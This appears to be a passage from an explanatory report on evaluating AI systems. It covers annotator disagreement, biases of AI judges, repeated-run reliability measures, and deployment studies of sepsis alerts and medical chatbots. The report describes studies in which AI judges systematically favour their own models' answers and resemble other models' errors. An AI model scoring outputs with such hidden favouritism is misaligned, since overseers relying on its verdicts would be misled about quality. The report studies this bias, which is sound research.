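| Identity | The annotator is not the kind of person the team wanted | Several crowdworkers secretly paste in answers from the same chatbot | Exclude those annotators |

The cause of disagreement matters because the wrong remedy can waste money or do harm. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers treated widespread disagreement as carelessness, rejected many annotators' work and refused to pay them. If the instructions were ambiguous, new annotators would have had the same trouble.

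A team can separate some of these causes by changing what it asks annotators. Adding a "cannot tell from this item" option helps distinguish impossible items from ambiguous instructions. Giving annotators the same items again after a delay helps distinguish random slips from stable opinions, but teams rarely do this. Only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported it. Neither step is enough to expose a shared blind spot, because annotators who miss an error will usually accept it again with equal confidence.

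### When disagreement is legitimate

Low agreement can be the correct result. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses "human label variation" to mean differences that remain when annotators use their best judgment and more than one label is plausible, which excludes slips of attention. Almost everyone will agree on whether a photo contains a bird, but people can reasonably differ on whether a comment is toxic. In one of Plank's examples, someone asks "Everything ok?" and gets the reply "I'm just mad at my agent", which could mean yes or no.

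In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) study enthymemes, which are arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. For example, one tweet says that someone who imposed a vaccine mandate should go to jail, but leaves the reader to supply the premise that mandates are morally wrong. At least three annotators labelled each of 1,482 tweets, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.516. Pastor and Oostdijk think some of the disagreement arose because the task was difficult and people labelled inconsistently, and some because people really do differ in how they infer what a writer meant.

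The disagreement contained useful information. In preliminary experiments, models trained on the full spread of labels could outperform models trained only on the majority label. The improvement was greatest on the tweets that annotators disagreed about most.

Majority labels can also mislead evaluators. Suppose 60% of readers would find each of 100 comments toxic. If the benchmark keeps only the majority label, a system that calls every comment toxic scores 100%, even though 40% of readers would disagree with each label. Plank recommends also comparing a system's probabilities with the distribution of human labels. A system that gives each comment a 60% chance of being toxic would do better on that comparison than one that gives each a 100% chance.

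This approach assumes that the minority has a reasonable view. If 40% of annotators accept a wrong date because they didn't look it up, a system shouldn't learn to be 40% sure of it. In the earlier example with 100 answers, if most of a larger panel missed the same subtle errors, a majority vote would discard the correct labels from the annotator who caught them. Evaluators have to find out why annotators disagree before deciding whether to keep the disagreement or correct it.

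Researchers can find disagreement between annotators only if the individual labels are kept. Plank urges researchers to release each annotator's labels, even if only for a small part of a dataset, along with information about the annotators. Fabbri and colleagues kept the ratings of SummEval's two panels separate, so Narayanan could compare them five years later. One widely available version of the dataset contains only an average score for each summary, and nobody could tell from it that the panels had disagreed.

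## Do AI judges correct human blind spots or repeat them?

Careful annotation is slow and expensive, so many evaluators now use AI judges instead. An AI judge might catch errors that people miss, because it can check every answer equally thoroughly and may draw on more knowledge than a crowdworker has. It might also miss the same errors, because it was trained on human-written text and often on human ratings.

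An evaluator gives the judge a prompt containing the task, the output and usually a rubric. The judge returns a score, such as 4 out of 5 for accuracy, or a verdict of right or wrong. In pairwise judging, it picks the better of two outputs or declares a tie. Some evaluators also supply a correct answer for comparison. Without one, the judge must rely on what it learned in training.

### Validating a judge against human labels

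Evaluators usually validate an AI judge by measuring its agreement with human labels, but this can't reveal errors in the labels. In the earlier example of 100 chatbot answers, both annotators missed the same 20 subtle errors. A judge that also missed them could reach a kappa of 0.90 with either annotator, while a perfect judge would reach only 0.39, so a team that chose between them by agreement would choose the judge that repeats the annotators' mistakes.

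The result also depends on which people supplied the labels. On the SummEval summaries, Narayanan found that one judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

Questions with verifiable answers test AI judges better than human preferences do. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on several datasets, including MT-Bench, which records people's preferences between chatbot answers, and JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.49 on MT-Bench and 0.88 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, nearly matched it on MT-Bench (0.47) but scored only 0.28 on JudgeBench. Based only on agreement with people's preferences, the two judges would seem about equally good.

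Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement overstates how well judges match people. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, but its kappa was only 0.49. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77 at the one-third chance rate they assume. The raw figure also excludes comparisons that people called ties, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

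### Position, length and formatting

Many judges favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins departed from one half. The departure was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. Qwen 3 8B also had the highest measurement reliability of the judges they reran, at 0.992, which means it repeated its errors almost perfectly.

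Order can often affect a judge's verdicts even when the judge shows almost no overall preference for either position, because it may lean towards the first answer on some items and the second on others. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had judges compare chatbot answers containing adverts, then swapped the order. On average, 30% to 32% of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts changed, as did 27% to 28% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose between summaries and could not declare a tie. Swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of their choices. Some reversals are unavoidable when two summaries are equally good, but an evaluator who shows each pair only once can't tell which verdicts would change if the order were swapped.

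The same judge can also behave differently on different material. Claude Haiku 4.5 had little position bias on MT-Bench (0.041). But *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 comparisons of SummEval summaries in which order affected the model's verdict, and in 794 of them the model chose whichever summary came second. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found that judges always declared a tie between two identical plain answers, and that order mattered only when one answer had formatting that looked like citations. This casts doubt on the finding in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) that position bias is now negligible, because that test used identical answers.

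Soumik's tests of length and formatting are more informative. Each used 50 pairs of answers with essentially the same content but different length or formatting, so an unbiased judge should have called them ties. The formatted answers used Markdown, which produces headings, bullet points and bold type. The table shows how often each judge preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus how often it preferred the other one.

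| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Most of the AI judges favored formatted answers more than people did. On 30 of the pairs, two annotators preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The samples are small and the models date from 2024 and 2025, but the judges seem to have added a bias of their own here.

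Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts on MT-Bench, even for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But ordinary answers differ in many ways besides length, so Soumik's controlled pairs are the better test. Newer judges still rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from US physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.3 places in the ranking. Part of that rise could be deserved, since a longer medical answer may be more complete.

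### Preference for their own answers

Ansari and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether judges favour their own answers. They compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so differences in quality between answers could not affect the result. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B.

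Counting only how often judges ranked their own answers above competitors' would have given a different impression of self-preference. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the panel also ranked it first. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8%, but the other judges ranked that answer even lower.

The judges did not know which model had written which answer. When the researchers revealed the names on 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Hiding names therefore does not remove the bias.

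The study doesn't establish that the judges were wrong to favour their own answers, because the physicians' review was incomplete. The numbers would look the same if GPT-5.6 Sol's answers had a real merit that the other judges missed. A more worrying explanation is that a model with a false belief about a drug may state it in an answer and later approve that answer because of the same belief.

An AI judge's preference for its own model doesn't always change the outcome. *AgentLens* (2026) compared coding agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with each model as the judge. Both judges preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average. Changing the judge moved the scores by only about 4% of their full range, though that could still decide a close contest. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for judges to be lenient with their own model family.

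### Different models, same mistakes

Choosing a judge from another company would solve the problem if different companies' models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

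On the first leaderboard, the average overlap in wrong answers was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the second it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company overlapped more, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies.

This distorts the scores a judge gives. Suppose a judge marks 100 four-option questions using its own answers, 80 of which are right. A weaker model gets 60 right, including 55 that the judge also gets right, so both are wrong on 15. If they share the same wrong answer on 9 of those, the judge gives the model 55 + 9 = 64. If they matched on only 5, as chance would predict, the score would be 60, which is correct. Now suppose a stronger model gets 90 right, 76 of them shared with the judge. Both are wrong on 6 questions, and even if they match on 4 of those, the judge gives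 the model only 76 + 4 = 80.

When Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, the judges overrated weaker models, especially those from their own company, and underrated stronger ones. A judge that checks someone else's reasoning may do better than one that only compares answers, because checking a solution can be easier than finding it.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) gave 39 models 8,707 questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to the judge, meaning how much their answers matched beyond what their accuracies would predict. Nine AI judges then marked the free-text answers without seeing the correct ones.

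All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The scored models' accuracy explained part of this, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and score remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

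Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that models from different developers made more similar mistakes as their accuracy rose. Errors in the answer keys could exaggerate this result and Kim and colleagues' similar one, because where the key is wrong, accurate models would all choose the correct answer and all be marked wrong. Both studies also used models that are now old, but their results are still a good reason not to treat a second model's approval as independent confirmation.

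### How many judges is a panel worth?

Some evaluators average the verdicts of several judges. If each judge's error has variance *σ*² and any two errors have correlation *r*, the variance of the average of *n* judges is *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. An average of *m* independent judges would have variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

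| Judges | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

However many judges join the panel, the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges.

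The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. Even when all nine judges agreed on the first set, they were wrong on 9.1% of the pairs. Mixing models from different companies barely helped, because their errors were almost as correlated as those of models from the same company. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

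Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the answer key is only a majority opinion. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges provided only as much information as 2.0 independent judges on RewardBench, where each item has a fixed correct choice. Human labels were less redundant. By a rough estimate, ten of them provided as much information as 4 to 6 independent labels, depending on the dataset.

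### Agreeing on the answer but not on the reason

Evaluators also use AI judges to explain why a system failed, which is harder to validate. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) gave twelve models mathematical word problems in eleven languages. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the responses and looked for causes of failure, such as "compositional collapse", in which a model identifies a detail of the problem and then drops or misuses it. Native speakers and two other AI judges checked a sample of 179 responses. The table gives their kappa with Claude Sonnet 5.

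| Rater | Was the answer right? | Was there a collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-32b | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The category might have been too vague, so Beesetty had a second native speaker for each language label the wrong answers again. Where both gave a definite label, the two sets of human labels agreed at 0.66. Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the human labelers' instructions, and its kappa with the second set rose from 0.15 to 0.64, so the original prompt had caused most of the disagreement. The human labels could still be wrong, because everyone saw the same example of a collapse and may have adopted the same narrow reading.

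The reported causes also depended on the arbitrary order in which the software tested for them. Half of the failures showed signs of more than one cause, and the software recorded only the first it found. Depending on the order, collapse's share of all failures ranged from 26% to 76%.

In one case, people noticed a flaw that the AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, missed. In the English version of two problems, a man's dogs have puppies "with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots. The correct answer to the translated problems is 11%, but the answer key gives 89%. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled 27 of the 32 responses to these translations as collapses, while the two sets of human labels included only 4 and 8 collapses.

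Comparing a judge with people can expose such problems, but many papers report no comparison. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Caban picked the papers to cover particular topics and known kinds of failure, so this is not an estimate for the whole field. Some of the 26 had no ratings to compare. Others, such as SWE-bench, use fixed tests, so they had no second rater.

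Evaluators can still compare a fixed grader with people. Caban cites a study by Gurram in which two annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.84. A grader that searched for matching text had a kappa of just 0.05 with each annotator. A single AI judge reached 0.57, and a panel of three reached 0.43.

Caban coded the papers alone and then had three AI models repeat the work. The four agreed closely on which statistic a paper reported (an alpha of 0.83), but much less on whether its authors had used statistics properly (0.54). As in Beesetty's study, raters agreed less when they had to interpret what they read. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations the AI models gave as evidence did not appear in the papers.

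### Where AI judges do well

AI judges are cheap enough that evaluators can check far more outputs with them than with human annotators. Soumik reported that a comparison cost about $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments in five weeks. The judges they reran were consistent, with an average measurement reliability of 0.94 on MT-Bench.

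The best judges are also accurate when an answer is objectively right or wrong. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the correct label about 96% of the time, while GPT-4o, from 2024, did so 67% of the time. This fits with the evidence on correlated errors, because better models can make fewer mistakes but share more of the ones they still make.

AI judges have also found flaws that experts missed. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged as unfair many SWE-bench Verified tests that engineers had approved, and the judges' accuracy on known cases suggests that most of those flags were right. People may be better at spotting tests that check too little. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers reported such tests more often than AI agents did.

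In these cases, checking the code or the answer can show who was right. A judge has less to correct when an evaluation measures what readers prefer, because the readers' choices define the right answer. The judge can only predict those choices, and none of the 21 judges in Norman and colleagues' study agreed with the preferences in MT-Bench at a kappa above 0.51.

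## How can a system that scores 97% be unreliable?

Even when every grade is correct, an average score may not show how a system fails. Suppose an evaluator asks a system 100 questions, once each, and it gets 97 right. It might have a 3% chance of failing any question, so the questions it fails would vary if the test were repeated. Or it might always fail the same three and get the rest right.

Random failures can affect any question, but asking again nearly always helps. If the system instead fails the same questions every time, asking again is useless, but an evaluator can find those questions and warn users about them. To distinguish the two cases, which a single run can't do, the evaluator can repeat the three failed questions, because a system with random failures would probably get them right the next time.

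### Right once or right every time

Evaluators who run each task several times can report two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. Pass@k suits code generation, where a programmer with good tests can generate several programs and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for tasks like customer service, where an agent has to get each case right the first time.

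If a system succeeds in *c* of *n* tries at a task, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tries from *n*. The evaluator then averages over tasks. A task with five successes in six tries has a pass@4 of 1, since any four tries include a success, but a pass^4 of only 5/15, or 0.33.

For a system that averages 97%, the two kinds of failure give these results:

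| | One try | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question has a 97% chance, and tries are independent | 97% | 99.9999% | 88.5% |
| 97% of questions are always right, the rest always wrong | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Most real systems fall between these extremes. In τ-bench, agents handled shop and airline requests from customers played by a language model. They passed if they left the company's database in the correct state and gave the customer the required information. GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, completed 61% of the shop tasks on an average try, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have handled some tasks much more reliably than others.

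### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer easy questions every time. The researchers, all at Google, wrote starting questions and kept 321 that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

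They then wrote close variants, for example with different names or a different layout, and again kept only those that at least one model got wrong. The variants tested whether success on one question carried over to similar ones, though such variants can also expose memorised answers. Four people attempted each original question without tools, and the researchers dropped the question if fewer than three succeeded. After further checks, they had 136 families of four questions, or 544 in all.

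Eighteen models answered every question six times, and an AI judge compared their answers with references. The strictest measure, family pass^4, is the chance of getting all 16 tries right when a model answers each question in a family four times. The five best models on that measure scored as follows:

| Model | One try | pass^4 on a single question | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
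| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Average | 96.9% | 95.5% | 85.8% |

Requiring four correct tries at the same question lowers these models' scores by only 1.4 points on average, so randomness explains little of the drop from 97% to 86%. The other 10 points come from requiring success on four different questions, any of which may be one that the model handles badly. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors almost all recur on the same questions. Its pass^4 was 97.5%, but it would have been 91.5% if every question had carried the same risk of error. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

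Even consistent failures make a system hard to trust if users can't predict them. A person who sees a model solve three versions of a puzzle will expect it to solve the fourth. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of four versions, it usually had trouble with exactly one and solved the other three every time. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version.

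About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, although only 58% of the questions included a picture. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). An AI judge classified the errors by cause, and a second one chose the same cause in 84% of cases. More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its family pass^4 from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

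### What selecting past failures does to the result

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had failed, so their results can't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. A model that fails one easy question in 1,000 could score 90% on a test made up mostly of the kind of questions it fails, and both figures would be correct. The selection also removes questions that the early models always got right, which leaves more fixed and intermittent failures than everyday use would produce.

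Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so those models' mistakes didn't determine which questions went in. They may still share weaknesses with their predecessors. Of the seven models used to select variants, three came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Since models from the same company tend to make similar mistakes, the selection may have favoured OpenAI, whose models took three of the top five places.

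"Easy for people" also needs qualification. People answered 90.8% of the final exam's starting questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Even that figure overstates how well people do, because the researchers had removed the questions that people found hardest. They didn't test people on the variants or on repeated tries, so nobody knows whether a typical person would beat 86%. The exam does show that these models have weak spots in tasks that most people can do, and that a high average doesn't reveal where those weak spots are.

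### Errors over many steps

A 3% failure rate matters more when a task has many steps. If a task requires all *N* steps to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the task succeeds with probability *p*ᴺ. At 97% per step, a 20-step task succeeds only 54% of the time.

The chance of finishing a task falls below half at 23 steps with 97% accuracy per step, at 69 steps with 99%, and at 693 steps with 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this reasoning to show that seemingly minor gains on short tasks can let a model complete much longer ones.

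Real agents don't follow the formula closely. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a record. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks individually, so the formula predicts that it would pass 35% of the 20-task chains, but it passed 72.7%. The test had only 11 chains of that length, so the 90% interval is wide, but its lower end (45.5%) is still above the prediction.

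The grading explains some of the difference, because an agent didn't have to pass every intermediate check again when working through a chain. Models that coped with the early tasks in a chain also tended to cope with the later ones. After Wan and colleagues set aside the chains that no model had passed, two of the remaining nine chains produced at least 167 of the 219 failures.

Agents can also correct their mistakes. If an agent makes an error in 3% of steps but repairs half of these errors before they do damage, it completes a 20-step task 74% of the time instead of 54%. But *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that agents fail on long tasks mainly because they rarely notice or reverse an early mistake, not because they make mistakes more often than on short tasks.

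### How many trials show that failures are rare?

A system that passes every test may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* independent successes is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An evaluator who sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the same rule for trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect.

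A hundred trials without a failure thus show only that the failure rate is below 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, or about 4,700 if one of them fails. Many safety tests are too small to show this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight sets of prompts for eliciting harmful outputs, the largest of which had 2,100. On AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, a model that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would get a perfect result 59% of the time.

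The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Asking 100 questions 30 times each gives 3,000 answers, but if the system fails on the same questions every time, those answers provide little more information than 100 trials.

Very large tests can distinguish between systems that get perfect scores on ordinary ones. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used an evaluation size of one million to estimate how often models fail school mathematics problems generated from templates. On one template, a version of gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061%. Each model would more likely than not score 100% on a test of 1,000 such problems.

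### Is consistency rising as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy had risen much more than consistency. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two agent benchmarks. Their overall reliability measure, which covers consistency, robustness and how well agents judge their own chances of success, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, a test of general assistants.

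Their consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. This separates consistency from accuracy, but it also means the score can stay the same while the agent becomes much more useful. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 90%, its consistency score is 0.64 both times, while its pass^4 rises from almost zero to 66%.

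Pass^k has risen. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, *GRADUS* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 90% of tries and had a pass^3 of 82%. GPT-4o averaged 61% on τ-bench's shop tasks, so its pass^3 there can't have been higher. The tests differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

On *Humanity's First Exam*, consistency has risen faster than accuracy in recent models. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the single-try score rose by 1.0 point and pass^4 on single questions rose by 2.6 points. From Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, the gains were 7.7 and 10.8 points. Pass^4 had more room to rise, but the gap between the two measures still shrank.

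Results are less encouraging on longer tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
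| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average, but Claude Opus 5 passed every run on almost twice as many tasks. GPT-6 Astra is newer than GPT-5.4 and has a lower average but is far more consistent. A company that can check results and safely retry might prefer Kimi-K3 to GPT-6 Astra, while one that lets an agent issue refunds unattended should prefer GPT-6 Astra. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark with five runs per task, shows the same trade-off. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 15 tasks on all five runs, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5, but Claude Opus 5.5 solved more tasks at least once (47 compared with 36).

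Repeated runs reveal only the failures that occur under the conditions of the test. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared agents on clean tasks and on versions with realistic hazards added. The five models that did best on the clean tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3% on the versions with hazards. For every model given four attempts at each task, more of the loss came from tasks it now failed on every attempt than from tasks it now solved only sometimes. An agent could therefore pass every run of a clean test and fail every run when conditions change.

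## What happened when high-scoring systems were put to use?

A test designer decides what input a system gets and what counts as success, whereas in real use patients, customers and colleagues decide what to tell the system and whether to act on its answer. A few studies have compared systems' test results with what happened in real use, or in conditions close to it.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when a score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model, which was a simple statistical one by today's standards.

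Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. NHLBI, the US research institute for heart, lung and blood diseases, reports that the model missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 hospitalizations that involved sepsis. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients. These figures imply that only about one alert in eight was correct.

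Epic's own tests had looked better partly because Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the results also looked better because the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection, so the model could score well by predicting what staff already knew.

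Researchers often summarize a sepsis prediction model by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of Epic's first model gave AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each health system can tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. For each health system, they found the alert threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

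| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites. This time the model did about as well in use, and better at two of the four systems. It also clearly beat the first version, which scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

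Even so, at least 74% of the alerts were false. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The same model score also meant different things in different places. If Michigan had used Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

The 60% figure leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before staff had a blood count, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores at that stage. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they were counted as missed, the model's detection rate would be about 42%.

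The study could make the new model look better than it is. To count as having sepsis, a patient needed antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and a doctor who sees an alert may order both. Only the new model's alerts reached doctors during the study. Sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels, though, so the alerts probably didn't add many cases to the count. The study also doesn't show whether the alerts helped patients, because it had no comparison group without them.

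### Chatbots and the public

In the sepsis study, the software collected the patient's data automatically. A chatbot depends on what people tell it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much this matters in a randomized trial with 1,298 UK adults. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.)

Participants read a scenario describing someone's symptoms and background. They chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The trial ran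 from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

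The conversations show where the information was lost:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names one | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Some of the loss came from people leaving out necessary information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of it. People also had trouble picking the right answer from several suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants named in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions.

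The models made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% probably exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model asked for all relevant conditions will often list several, which gives it more chances to be right. This doesn't affect the choice of action, where the gap was about 12 points. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone who is really ill might describe the symptoms better, or be too frightened to think clearly.

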